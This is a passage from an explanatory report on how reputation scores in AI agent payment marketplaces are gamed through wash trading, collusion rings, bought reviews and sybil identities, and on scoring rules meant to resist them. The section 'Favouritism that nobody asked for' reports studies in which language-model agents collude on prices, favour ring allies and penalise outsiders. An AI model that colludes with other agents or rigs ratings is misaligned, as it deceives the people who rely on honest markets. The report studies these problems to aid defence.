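They also checked how far the second row depends on shared funding. Its three largest groups account for 51.2 per cent of all payments, and each shows at least one further sign of common control. In the largest, the seller returned nearly all its takings to the funder. In another, 70 per cent of the payers made their first payment on the same day. In the third, money came back to the funder 16 seconds after the funder had sent it to a payer. If every group without a further sign consisted of unrelated parties, the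 circular and linked payments together would fall from 85.0 to 72.4 per cent of the total. This range reflects uncertainty about the weakly supported groups, but it is not a measured error rate, because nobody knows the true controllers.

Excluding exchanges worked in at least one case. The three wallets that made 27.1 million payments to themselves had received their first money from Binance and Gate, two large exchanges. A rule that grouped wallets by first funder without excluding exchanges could have merged them with other customers of Binance and Gate. Ling and colleagues classified the three wallets only by their payments to themselves.

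For payments outside any known group, Ling and colleagues tried to judge the payers by behaviour alone. Seven people independently labelled 500 payers as organic, non-organic or ambiguous. Models trained on the clear cases then classed 87.8 per cent of the remaining 457,400 payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. The models agreed well with the labels, but the labels were opinions, since nobody had identified the wallets' owners. The researchers warn that the labellers may have relied on stereotypes about bots, and they exclude this estimate from their main results.

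Independent trade could be worth anywhere from $187,861 to $20.3 million (45.9 per cent of the total value). The lower figure counts only payments that demonstrably went from outside any linked group to a service in the main public catalogue. The upper figure includes all payments that were not provably fictitious, because payments to unlisted sellers may also be genuine.

*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) examined a single x402 implementation on Base and found 432,913 payments worth $130,171. Most of the value came from one day, when money cycled back to its senders. Ramji and colleagues later collected 66.1 million payments worth $6.1 million across 16 blockchains, from 23 March to 26 August 2026, but did not sort them by who controlled the wallets. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) studied 386,665 ERC-8004 identities, more than twice the 173,473 in Xiong and colleagues' data. *A dataset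 of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Yulin Liu, 2026) documents the first 10,000 identities on Ethereum. These records give researchers more material, but they do not replace a test against wallets with known owners.

P can also hide the return of its money. Its seller deposits its income at an exchange, and P later withdraws a different amount to new wallets. The blockchain shows a seller depositing income and an exchange paying out to customers, as it would for an honest business. Only the exchange can link the two, using its account records, so a marketplace without access to those records would count the new wallets as independent buyers.

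## What the principal's identity cannot show

Suppose the exchange opened its records and the marketplace knew who controlled every agent and wallet. Same-principal exclusion would then remove every rating P gives its own agents, but it would not affect praise P gets from other principals.

### Praise between principals

P's transcription agent has four honest ratings of 60. Another person, Q, owns a proofreading agent with the same record. They agree to rate each other's agent 100. In both cases the rater and the rated agent have different principals, so exclusion removes neither rating, and both scores rise to (4 × 60 + 100) / 5 = 68. If the marketplace doesn't limit votes per principal, each can rate the other's agent eight times and lift both scores to 86.7, as much as P gained from eight wallets of its own.

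Under a limit of one vote per principal, P and Q need more partners. In a ring of k principals who all praise one another, each agent gains k − 1 votes:

score = (4 × 60 + (k − 1) × 100) / (4 + k − 1)

A ring of five brings every agent in it to 80, and a ring of thirteen brings every agent to 90. Requiring a purchase before each rating adds little to the cost. P normally pays an independent seller the full price, but here the seller buys from P in return, so both lose only the fees.

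A marketplace can search for pairs that praise each other, and the ring can avoid forming any:

```
P  -- praises -->  Q's agent
Q  -- praises -->  R's agent
R  -- praises -->  P's agent
```

The marketplace could search for loops of three as well, but the ring can use longer ones, and honest businesses that buy from one another also form loops.

Rings are much weaker when somebody else chooses the raters. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated scientific conferences whose authors review each other's papers. If a paper gets R reviewers drawn at random from A − 1 other people, m of whom are allies of its author, the expected number of allies among its reviewers is

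E = Rm / (A − 1)

With 10,000 reviewers, four per paper and a ring of 20, an ally reviewed only 0.77 per cent of the ring's papers, and collusion got 0.243 per cent of them accepted. When the researchers let allies ask to review each other's papers and granted each request with a probability of 30 per cent, collusion got 71 per cent accepted. If m allies ask to review a paper and each request is granted with probability π, the chance that at least one of them is assigned to it is at least 1 − (1 − π)ᵐ, however many other reviewers there are.

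In an agent marketplace, buyers choose their own sellers, so π is effectively 1 and a larger market offers no protection. The marketplace could pay randomly chosen agents to place trial orders and count only those agents' ratings, but someone would have to pay for the orders.

Discarding the highest and lowest ratings before averaging removed 31 per cent of a ring's advantage in Li and colleagues' smaller simulations, which had 50 reviewers. If Q alone rates P's agent 100, this method discards that rating and returns the agent's score to 60. But with a ring of nine, the agent has four ratings of 60 and eight of 100, so discarding one of each raises its average from 86.7 to 88.

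### Reviews bought from real customers

P can also pay for ratings from strangers who want no ratings in return. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) describes how this worked on Amazon before agent marketplaces. Sellers advertised in private Facebook groups. From March to October 2020, the researchers counted about 23 such groups on an average day, with about 16,000 members each, although some people belonged to several. A recruited customer searched for the product, bought it with their own money, posted a five-star review and received a refund through PayPal. For about 15 per cent of products, sellers also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24.

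Sellers accepted only reviewers in the United States who had reviewed products before, and usually asked them to wait ten days before posting. Amazon marked the reviews as verified purchases. A perfect principal map would have shown nothing wrong, because each reviewer was a separate person with no stake in the seller's company.

Research assistants picked posts from these groups between October 2019 and June 2020 and identified about 1,500 products, which the researchers then tracked on Amazon. When the assistants first saw recruiting posts for them, the products had a median rating of 4.5 stars and only about 8 per cent had no reviews, so most were neither new nor badly rated. After recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. That average fell back within two to four weeks, but sales stayed higher for longer.

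The paid reviewers had to buy the product, so each campaign produced false orders as well as false reviews. To separate the campaigns' effect on sales from the effects of advertising or price cuts, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio used a short period in which Amazon deleted large numbers of reviews. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before the deletions did not get the usual boost in reviews, so they served as a comparison group. The comparison showed that manipulated ratings substantially improved a product's sales rank.

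Some economists have argued that bought reviews can work like advertising, because good sellers gain most from attracting their first customers. The Amazon data mostly contradict this. Once sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose, including for new products, and these reviewers complained more about quality. Amazon eventually deleted about half of the reviews of the sampled products, but took more than 100 days on average.

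A seller could quickly recover the cost of a bought review. In the researchers' example, a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. Including sales tax, the PayPal fee and Amazon's 8 per cent commission, one review costs the seller about $19.40. A genuine sale earns $8, so the seller breaks even after 2.4 extra sales. A software agent that charges $25 for a job might spend only $1 on computing. With the same tax and fees, a bought review would cost its owner about $5.40, and a genuine sale would earn $22, enough to buy four more reviews.

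### Missed links and false links

Real principal maps have errors that help P further. P may use a nominee, who lends P a name, or a shell company, which has no business of its own. It may also rent somebody's credential and run an agent under it. In each case the map lists the wrong principal, so P's agent gets another vote, just as it would from a bought review. A rented credential is more convenient for P than a paid reviewer because P can use it to rate all its agents without asking anyone again.

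False links can arise when unrelated principals share a custodian, a hosting company or a supplier of ready-made agents. Even a fairly accurate test produces many false links when few pairs share a principal. Suppose a marketplace tests 100,000 pairs of raters and sellers, and 2 per cent of them share a principal. The test catches 90 per cent of those pairs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others:

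| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same principal | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Different principals | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Only 1,800 of the 6,700 flags, or 27 per cent, are correct. Applying a second test with the same error rates to the flagged pairs would leave 1,620 true and 245 false links, raising the share of correct flags to 87 per cent. This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which they are not if a shared wallet provider can trigger both.

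If a marketplace tests every possible pair of agents, a larger share of its flags will be wrong as the market grows. If each principal has ten agents, about 0.9 per cent of all pairs in a market of 1,000 agents share a principal, but only 0.09 per cent do in a market of 10,000. In the larger market, fewer than 2 per cent of the test's flags would be right. A marketplace should therefore test only pairs in which one agent rated the other, because self-dealing is likely to be more common among them.

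Whether 27 per cent is good enough depends on what the marketplace does with the flags. If each pair stands for one rating and the marketplace leaves out all the flagged ones, the share of ratings that come from self-dealing falls from 2 to 0.2 per cent, but 5 per cent of the honest ratings are lost. That is worthwhile for an average score. But if the marketplace banned everyone it flagged, almost three in four of the accusations would be wrong.

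The bargain also assumes that false links affect sellers at random, but they are likely to cluster around particular providers. A seller whose customers mostly use the same wallet provider as the seller could lose nearly all its ratings, while a competitor with the same share of honest customers loses none.

### Whose agent is it?

Sometimes a link is hard to judge because it is unclear who the principal is. One company may develop an agent's software, another may operate the agent on its servers, and a third may use it to do business. The user is usually the principal, because the agent acts for the user and follows the user's instructions. But an operator that can change those instructions also has some control, and a developer may profit when agents built on its software look good.

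Suppose P's agent has five ratings. An unconnected law firm gave it 60, a bookshop whose agent runs the same developer's software gave it 70, and a clinic whose agent runs on the same operator's servers gave it 80. P's agent also built a purchasing agent for a client, who now runs it, and that agent gave 90. The last rating, 100, came from a company with the same parent company as P. The marketplace's definition decides which ratings count:

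| Ratings the marketplace leaves out | Ratings that count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Those from P itself | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 80 |
| Also those from P's corporate group | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 75 |
| Also those from agents that P's agent built | 60, 70, 80 | 70 |
| Also those from agents with the same operator | 60, 70 | 65 |
| Also those from agents with the same developer | 60 | 60 |

The last two rules would be too broad in most markets. A few companies supply the language models that most agents use, and treating each company as the principal of all those agents would erase most ratings. An operator should count as a principal if it decides whom the agents hire or what ratings they give, but not merely because it rents out the server they run on.

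The marketplace needs an ownership threshold for treating companies in a corporate group as one principal. If one company must own more than half of the other, P can hold 49 per cent of a company and control it by a private agreement, and the two will still count as separate principals. A lower threshold would group together companies that merely have an investor in common.

The purchasing agent is harder to classify. Its client controls it, pays for its orders and loses money if it chooses badly, so its rating is formally independent. But P's agent wrote its instructions, which might tell it to prefer P's services and rate them generously. A marketplace could count the rating once the client had reviewed the instructions or obtained new ones from somebody else. It could also show who built each rater and let buyers decide.

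### Favouritism that nobody asked for

Agents might also favour each other without a principal telling them to. Reid and colleagues describe agents as "colluding" when their behaviour has the pattern and effect of collusion, without implying intent. Most experiments have looked for collusion in prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model sellers designed to value future profits raised prices by 22 per cent without any agreement. Three sellers raised them by 36 per cent, and five by 3 per cent. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning program prevented sustained coordination.

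Communication helps sellers coordinate. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three sellers that could exchange messages. One would try a higher price and the others would follow, although their prompts didn't mention cooperation. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers also colluded more when they could send messages, but they often earned less as a result.

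Small differences in the wording of agents' instructions can also substantially change how far prices rise, according to earlier work summarised in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that automatically refining sellers' prompts for profit made their coordination more stable. A principal who asked only for higher earnings could therefore end up with a colluding agent.

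Other market simulations produced the opposite result. In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five firms run by language models sold the same product. When each customer compared three firms, those run by Gemini 3 Flash undercut each other until 87 per cent of them went bankrupt, while none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt.

High prices do not by themselves prove collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion depends on how sellers would react to each other, and that prices can also stay high because agents misread their market. In a pilot in *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of sellers using GPT-6-Luna met the researchers' test for collusion in three of five markets. But when a new agent with no shared history replaced one of the sellers, it opened with a price higher than a monopolist would charge.

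Ratings pose the same problem. If P's agent and Q's agent rate each other 95, they may have a pact, or they may rate everybody 95. Their ratings of other agents would help distinguish the two. The pricing experiments do not show which is more likely, because a seller profits directly from a higher price, whereas an agent gains from praising a stranger only if it expects something in return.

Li and colleagues came closer to testing ratings when they replaced some of their simulated reviewers with language models. Fifty agents played ten rounds, including two rings of five. Ring members using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave allies the top score 88 to 100 per cent of the time. When all papers had the same submission limit, they also marked down outsiders' papers in 75 per cent of opportunities, compared with 12 per cent for reviewers outside the rings.

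Some of that hostility made sense, because the members were trying to get the whole ring's papers accepted. The researchers therefore told members to count only their own papers. The rate fell to 39 per cent, still far above that of the other reviewers, and a second model, Qwen3.7-Flash, showed a similar gap. Merely belonging to a group apparently made the models harsher towards outsiders. However, the researchers had created the rings and offered collusion as an explicit option, so the result shows how models behave when invited to collude.

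Agents might also prefer work by their own model, though the evidence is mixed. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 score how well seven models, including itself, handled customers' complaints. It ranked DeepSeek-V4-Pro slightly above itself. *DecisionBench* (2026) counted how often agents passed work to models from their own vendor. GPT-5.5 did so 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, though in only 52 delegations. Anthropic's models showed no preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its own vendor less often than expected by chance.

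A name alone seems to matter less. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) gave four models plans for defending computer systems and changed the labels naming the model that wrote each plan. On average, seeing its own name did not change the score a model gave. That rules out a large effect of the name in this test, but a model could still favour its own style without knowing who wrote the text.

Models also share preferences for sellers they have no connection with. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 models on searches for products, hotels and papers, and found that they largely agreed on which websites they preferred. When an item from a preferred site met one requirement fewer than an item from a disliked site, the models still chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), some models under certain conditions always took the first offer they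 received, so a fast seller could win orders from many unrelated principals.

Adding more raters does not cancel out a preference they share. If twenty customers use the same model and it overrates P's translations by five points, their average is also five points too high. The principal map does not reveal this, because it correctly shows twenty independent customers. A marketplace that knew which model each rater used could average within each model first, but agents do not have to disclose it.

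### What verified identity still changes

The map is still useful when principals collude, because P has to find real accomplices. Eight ratings from anonymous wallets on Base cost P a few cents, while eight from separate verified principals would cost about $50 at the average commission that Amazon sellers offered in 2020. Each accomplice also knows what P did and can report it.

Penalties also become more effective. An accomplice who wants only money will accept a bribe b if

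b > q × L

where q is the chance of getting caught and L is what the accomplice then loses. With an anonymous wallet, L is close to zero, because a new one costs almost nothing. A verified principal can lose the right to trade in the marketplace. If the marketplace catches one bought rating in twenty, deterring somebody who accepts $6.24 requires a loss of at least $125. A language company with regular customers would lose far more than that, but somebody who registered only to sell ratings might lose nothing of value.

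The Amazon case suggests that recruitment can still be easy. Amazon could ban reviewers who took part, and Facebook periodically deleted the groups, but they quickly re-emerged. Likewise, in Li and colleagues' simulations, detection flagged about 324 pairs per run when agents could choose their allies freely, but this did not restore the quality of the accepted papers.

A marketplace can look for bought praise in the ratings themselves. If Q rates P's agent 100 when four other customers gave it 60, and Q gives most agents about 70, Q's rating stands out. Bought ratings are much harder to spot where most honest customers also give top marks, as on Amazon. Many poor ratings after a campaign of bought praise are better evidence, but by then customers have paid for bad work.

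### Paying raters to tell the truth

Another approach is to pay raters so that honesty earns more than lying. In *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism*, Jurca and Faltings proposed paying for a report only if it matched the next report about the same agent. If an agent usually behaves as it did last time, an honest rater is more likely than a liar to match the next honest report. The scheme works only while fewer than half of all reports are false, and it assumes that raters do not collude.

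The reason for that assumption becomes clear in an example from Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*. Good plumbers satisfy 90 per cent of customers and bad ones 15 per cent, and Alice thinks that her plumber has an 80 per cent chance of being good. If he does good work, she expects another customer to be satisfied with a probability of 87 per cent. If he does bad work, this falls to 39 per cent. The marketplace pays $1.54 for a positive report that matches another customer's and $2.62 for a matching negative one. If the other customer is honest, Alice can expect:

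| Alice's experience | If she reports "good" | If she reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad work | $0.60 | $1.60 |

A customer earns a dollar more by reporting honestly, whether or not the work is satisfactory. Before the job, she puts the chance of satisfactory work at 75 per cent, so an honest report is worth about $1.40 on average. But if all customers agree to report "good" whatever happens, each gets $1.54 every time, and if they all agree to report "bad", each gets $2.62.

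Jurca and Faltings solve this by comparing at least four reports and paying the most when all but one of the others agree with the rater. Even good plumbers sometimes fail, so honest reports will often include a dissenting one, while unanimous praise earns almost nothing. How well such payments work depends on what the colluding raters can do:

| Who colludes | What they can do | Can payments make honesty the best choice? |
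|---|---|---|
| All raters | Agree beforehand on one rule for everyone | Yes, with at least four reports |
| All raters | Agree beforehand on a different rule for each | Partly: lying can remain stable, but not to everyone's benefit |
| All raters | Compare experiences before reporting | No |
| All raters | Share their earnings | No |
| Some raters | Coordinate but keep their own earnings | Usually, if they are no more than half |
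| Some raters | Act for one principal, who takes all the earnings | Yes, with at least one honest report, but at a high price |

In the researchers' simulations, protecting against colluding raters who keep their own earnings cost almost nothing extra while fewer than a third colluded, but the cost rose steeply above that. A principal that controls several raters can accept a loss on one report to earn more on another. The required payments were therefore higher at every share of colluding raters, and they grew exponentially once the principal controlled more than half the reports.

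The payments also have to outweigh whatever the rater gains from lying. In the plumber example, they make honesty worth one dollar more than lying. If P offers a $6.24 bribe, the marketplace would have to multiply the payments by at least 6.24, and an honest report would then cost it about $8.80 on average. That is more than the $5 price of a translation, and the marketplace would have to pay it to every honest rater, while P would bribe only the few it needed. P's own raters are even harder to deter, because P also weighs the future sales that a better score might bring.

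The method needs four ratings, which many agents on ERC-8004 don't have. It also assumes that the service's quality stays constant and that raters start with the same beliefs about it. Jurca and Faltings considered arrangements without side payments realistic because small payments between colluders were difficult and expensive to make. Agents that use x402 can already send each other payments of less than a cent, and can compare their experiences before any of them submits a rating.

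## Scores that do not need to know the principal

Paying raters for honest reports fails once they pool their earnings, and a principal map does not show which raters have agreed to pool. A marketplace can instead accept that some of its customers are fake and look for a scoring rule that gives them little influence. Ideally, the rule would be sybilproof, meaning that nobody gains by creating extra identities.

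### Why a rule that treats everyone alike fails

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric rule is sybilproof, except trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score. A rule is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of ratings or payments, so two identities that swap places in the pattern also swap scores. The plain mean that ERC-8004 returns, a median, and a count of buyers are all symmetric.

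A principal can defeat a symmetric scoring rule by copying the whole market. Suppose Q owns the best translation agent and P owns the worst. P creates a fake copy of every buyer and seller, including Q's agent, and has the copies pay and rate one another exactly as the originals did. The copy of Q's agent then has the same position among the copies as Q's agent has among the originals, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score. P now owns an agent tied for first place. If P makes nine copies of the market, it owns nine of the ten tied agents, and a buyer that picks among them at random will hire from P nine times out of ten.

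Copying the 24.4 million x402 payments in the data that Ramji and colleagues used would cost about $415,000 at the average fee of 1.7 cents, so nobody would attack a large market this way. But a real attacker rarely needs a full copy. Loiseau's lecture course *Network Economics* (2016) gives a stronger version of the result, that no symmetric rule is safe even if the attacker can add only one identity. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, is symmetric and therefore fails.

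The result does not apply to same-principal exclusion because the exclusion is not symmetric. It treats two raters in identical positions differently if only one of them shares a principal with the seller. A marketplace without a principal map needs some other information that P cannot copy.

### Starting from the buyer

The law firm has such information in its own records. It knows which identity is its own and whom it has paid. In P's copied market, a false law firm has paid the false twin of Q's agent, but the real law firm has never dealt with either. If the law firm trusts only sellers it can reach through a chain of dealings that begins with itself, everyone in the copy scores zero.

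The drawback of this approach is that a seller has a different score for each buyer instead of a single score, and no score for a buyer with no record.

Starting from the buyer is also not enough to prevent Sybil attacks. In personalised PageRank, a walker starts at the buyer, follows links at random with a preference for heavier ones, and occasionally returns to the start. A seller's score is the share of time the walker spends there. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes how an attacker exploits this by creating a second identity and connecting it to the first with very heavy links in both directions, so that a walker who reaches either one keeps moving between them. To resist such attacks, a scoring rule also has to stop links between the attacker's own identities from adding to the trust that enters from outside.

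Maximum flow does this by treating trust like water in pipes. Each link has a capacity, the most that one party is willing to trust another with, and a seller's score is the largest amount that can flow to it from the buyer. Suppose the capacities are:

```
law firm             -- $20 -->  court-records agent
law firm             -- $10 -->  proofreading agent
court-records agent  --  $5 -->  P's agent
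proofreading agent   --  $3 -->  P's agent
```

P's agent scores 8. P can add a thousand identities behind it and give each a link of $1,000, but none of them can score more than 8, because all flow to them must pass through the last two links. A set of links that separates the buyer from the seller is called a cut. No flow can exceed the capacity of any cut, and only honest parties can increase the capacity of this one.

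A rule is value-sybilproof if no extra identity can score higher than its creator would have scored alone, and rank-sybilproof if no extra identity can catch up with a competitor that was ahead of its creator. The sources disagree about maximum flow: Stannat and colleagues call it both, while Loiseau calls it only value-sybilproof. An example supports Loiseau if P can withdraw its own links. Suppose the law firm trusts P's agent with $5 and Q's with $3, and P's agent trusts Q's with $4. Q scores 3 + 4 = 7 and P scores 5. If P stops trusting Q, Q falls to 3 and P moves ahead without gaining any trust. Loiseau lists PathRank, which scores a seller by its shortest path from the buyer, as both value-sybilproof and rank-sybilproof.

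### Many identities behind one link

Maximum flow limits the score of each of P's identities but not their combined score. Stannat and colleagues studied this problem in networks such as those for file sharing, where participants work for one another without payment and prefer to help those who have helped others. The network records how much work each participant has done for every other. An attack is strongly beneficial if the attacker's identities get work from honest participants without doing any for them, or if the ratio of work received to work done grows without limit as the attacker adds identities.

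Suppose P does five hours of honest work for the law firm, then creates a hundred identities and records that each did five hours of work for P. Under maximum flow, each identity scores 5 with the law firm. Together they score 500 for five hours of real work, and P can double that by creating another hundred. Stannat and colleagues call this a parallel attack. In a serial attack, each false identity is recorded as having worked for the one before it, and the credit passes down the chain.

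They proved that a strongly beneficial attack exists under any rule with four properties:

- Identities with no links do not affect anyone's score.
- Apart from the one computing the scores, the rule treats identities alike.
- Anyone at the end of a chain of work from the viewer earns some credit.
- A second helper of the same participant does not reduce the first one's credit.

An earlier proof by Seuken and Parkes used only the first three, but Stannat and colleagues found that it did not count P's honest work for the law firm in the cost.

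To prevent the attack, a rule must lack the last property. If the hundred identities together get no more than one would have got alone, each scores at most 0.05 on average and P gains nothing by adding more. The rule must also keep the total credit along a chain finite and limit what a participant gains from being reachable by several paths. But five translators who have each done five hours for an honest agency must then also share the credit that one of them would have received alone. Stannat and colleagues accept that such a rule underrates some honest participants and so gives them less reason to contribute.

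Their standard is also loose, because it rules out only unlimited gains. A rule under which P gets back a thousand hours for each hour of work would pass. Limiting scores also does not always limit the work an attacker can obtain. Personalised PageRank scores never exceed 1, yet the attack with two heavily linked identities can still yield unlimited work. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022), a later paper from the same university, describes a trade-off in reputation systems between generality, independence from trusted parties and Sybil resistance, and aims for a system that tolerates Sybils.

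### How Anduin ranks sellers

Agents in a marketplace seldom declare how much they trust one another, so Ramji and colleagues built Anduin, their ranking system for x402 sellers, using only the payments between agents. It needs no ratings, credentials or changes to the payment protocol.

Anduin places buyers on one side of a graph and sellers on the other, and links a buyer to a seller if it paid that seller in the past 90 days. The weight of the link is the amount paid. An agent that both buys and sells appears once on each side. To find new sellers for the law firm, Anduin takes three steps:

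1. It goes from the law firm to the sellers the firm has already paid, called known sellers.
2. From each known seller, it goes to the seller's other buyers, the law firm's fellow customers.
3. From each fellow customer, it goes to the other sellers that customer has paid. Those new to the law firm are the candidates.

Anduin can turn these paths into a score in three ways, illustrated here with an example from the study. The law firm has paid a court-records agent $4. A bank has paid the court-records agent and a translation agent $8 each, and a clinic has paid each of them $1. How high should the translation agent score with the law firm?

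| Score | How it uses the law firm's $4 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Bank and clinic share it | smaller of 4 and 8 + 1 | 4 |
| Sum | Each can use all of it, separately | smaller of 4 and 8, plus smaller of 4 and 1 | 5 |
| Amplified | It counts once per fellow customer, in a common pool | smaller of 2 × 4 and 8 + 1 | 8 |

The flow score is ordinary maximum flow. It often fails to separate good candidates, because several can use up everything the law firm has spent and end in a tie. The sum score treats each additional fellow customer as further evidence. If b is the buyer, c a fellow customer, t the candidate and w(x, y) the amount that x paid y, it is

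bridge(c) = Σ min(w(b, p), w(c, p)), over all known sellers p

sum score of t = Σ min(bridge(c), w(c, t)), over all fellow customers c

The clinic uses only $1 of its own $4 in the sum score. The amplified score lets the bank use the other $3. For each known seller, this score multiplies the law firm's payment by the number of fellow customers who have paid both that seller and the candidate, then computes the maximum flow.

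### Why false customers have to spend real money

Suppose P wants its new translation agent to rank higher on the law firm's list. Ramji and colleagues assume that P owns none of the law firm's known sellers and that no honest customer has paid the new agent. Every path to that agent then runs through a wallet that P controls. That wallet counts as a fellow customer only if it has paid a known seller, so P has to pay a seller it does not own.

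Let m be the total that P's wallets have paid to known sellers. The links between those sellers and P's wallets form a cut with capacity m, so the flow score cannot exceed m. In the sum score, each wallet contributes at most what it paid to known sellers, so all the wallets together contribute at most m. The amplified score enlarges only the links that leave the law firm. The cut between the sellers and P's wallets still has capacity m, so this score cannot exceed m either.

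P gains nothing by dividing the money among wallets, since m = 10 whether one wallet pays a known seller $10 or a hundred wallets pay ten cents each. Enormous payments between P's own wallets and its agent don't help either, because the narrower link determines the score. The flow score is also limited to what the law firm has paid its known sellers, and P cannot raise that limit however much it spends.

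The proof does not require knowing who owns the wallets. If P and Q refund each other's purchases, they count as one attacker, and m is the total they pay to outsiders. The bound therefore also covers collusion between principals, which same-principal exclusion misses.

### The test on x402 payments

Ramji and colleagues had data on 66 million x402 payments and built the graph from those made in the 90 days before 21 June 2026. They checked whether each score predicted the first new seller that a buyer paid in the following 30 days. Only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers in the graph paid anyone in those 30 days. The test covers only the 813 who chose a new seller that already had at least two customers, or 0.6 per cent of the buyers in the graph.

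The attack cost is again the least that the owner of an imaginary new seller would have to spend, using any number of fake buyers. The baseline is a simple recommendation method used by online shops, which counts how many fellow customers have paid each candidate.

| Score | Actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Cost of a place in every buyer's top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
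| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |
| Count of fellow customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |

The amplified score predicts buyers' choices almost as well as the simple count, with a difference of about three buyers, and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The flow score is much less accurate because several candidates tied for 78 per cent of buyers. No method could have predicted every choice, because 9 per cent of buyers had no path to the seller they went on to pay.

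In the introduction to their paper, Ramji and colleagues give a slightly better accuracy of 23.6 per cent and an attack cost of 20 per cent of what the 813 buyers had spent. But these figures come from different versions of the score. The attack cost applies when links are weighted by dollars, including fees. The accuracy applies when they are weighted by the logarithm of the dollars, which stops a few large payments from dominating. Logarithms favour an attacker who splits its money. An honest customer's $100 counts as log(101), or about 4.6. P can match this with 21 wallets that each pay a known seller 25 cents, because 21 × log(1.25) is about 4.7. The attack costs roughly $6, assuming that the law firm has also paid that known seller $100. Counting payments instead of dollars is weaker still, because each additional unit costs P little more than a fee.

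Counting the days on which a customer paid gave the best accuracy, 25.5 per cent with the amplified score. Ramji and colleagues left this method out of the cost comparison because they could not put a price on waiting. P's software can wait at almost no cost, but the delay would at least slow an attack.

Accuracy in this test means predicting what buyers did, but buyers may have chosen badly, and some may not have been independent. Ling and colleagues found that 85 per cent of the x402 payments they studied on Base were circular or stayed within linked groups of wallets, whereas Ramji and colleagues removed only payments from a wallet to itself. If an operator's wallets all move to its next seller together, a score based on fellow customers' choices will predict the move very well, whether or not the seller is good.

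### What the attack cost leaves out

The total of $8,259 hides large differences between buyers. The table shows the cost of first place when P targets only those who spend most:

| Buyers targeted | Their spending in 90 days | Cost: amplified score | Share of spending | Cost: count of fellow customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest | $12,612 | $291 | 2.3% | $1.86 |
| The 10 largest | $22,981 | $4,138 | 18.0% | $14 |
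| The 79 largest | $37,566 | $5,490 | 14.6% | $53 |
| All 813 | $41,331 | $8,259 | 20.0% | $358 |

The largest buyer accounts for almost a third of all spending, and P can reach the top of that buyer's list for less than $300 under any of the three Anduin scores. The proof shows how much score a dollar can buy, but P needs only enough to beat the honest seller in first place. Where few fellow customers have paid that seller, its score is low and P can overtake it cheaply. P would then recover $291 by winning a few per cent of the buyer's orders, provided its agent costs little to run.

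P may not lose the $291. Ramji and colleagues count money paid to outside sellers as lost, but P gets court records, computing time or data in return. If P's business needs these anyway, P can order them through its false customers, and the attack costs little more than the fees. P can also resell what it does not need. The bound is most meaningful for services that are useless to anyone but the buyer who ordered them.

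The same purchases can promote more than one agent. Once P's wallets are fellow customers of the law firm, they can also pay P's second and third agents, and the money returns to P each time. Each agent's score stays within m, but P can fill the first ten places on the list for the cost of promoting one agent, plus fees. This is the parallel attack of Stannat and colleagues again. The study did not estimate its cost because it added only one seller.

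The proof's assumptions also matter more when one principal has several agents. Suppose P's transcription agent has done $5 of good work for the law firm, which makes it a known seller. P can then have a hundred wallets each pay $5 to that agent and $5 to the translation agent. All the money returns to P, and the translation agent reaches a sum or amplified score of 500 for less than $7 in fees, whereas its flow score would stop at 5. If a principal map, even one with gaps, shows that the two agents share a principal, the marketplace can ignore paths that lead from one to the other.

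The bound also fails if honest customers have already paid the agent that P wants to promote. In the example with the bank and the clinic, suppose the translation agent is P's, the bank is an honest customer, and the clinic is one of P's wallets. Without the clinic, the amplified score is 4. With it, the law firm's $4 counts twice and the score rises to 8, so P gains four points by spending $1. One cent would have been enough, because even a tiny payment adds a fellow customer. In the sum score, a false customer that pays one cent adds only one cent. P's gain in the amplified score cannot exceed what honest customers have paid plus what P pays outsiders, but the part that depends on honest payments costs P almost nothing.

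P can also get around the bound by bribing the bank. The bank paid the court-records agent $8 for its own reasons, long before P approached it. If P pays the bank a commission to buy from P's translation agent and refunds the purchase, the translation agent gains a well-connected customer. The proof treats a bribed bank as the attacker's, so the bank's old $8 counts towards m, although P pays only the commission.

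Anduin produces no scores for a buyer that has never paid anyone. Ramji and colleagues suggest that such buyers start from a list of approved sellers, and a single purchase is then enough to produce a first ranking. A new seller has no score until one of the buyer's fellow customers tries it. Sharing a wallet among several agents distorts the ranking, because Anduin treats the purchases of, for example, a translation agent and a trading agent as the tastes of one customer.

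### AgentValve: limiting payments

A ranking tells the law firm whom to hire, but not how much money to risk. AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues designed and tested as a prototype, does not rank sellers. It decides whether a payment may go through. A program on a blockchain keeps a network of trust links between agents, each with a capacity in the currency of payment. A $5 purchase works as follows:

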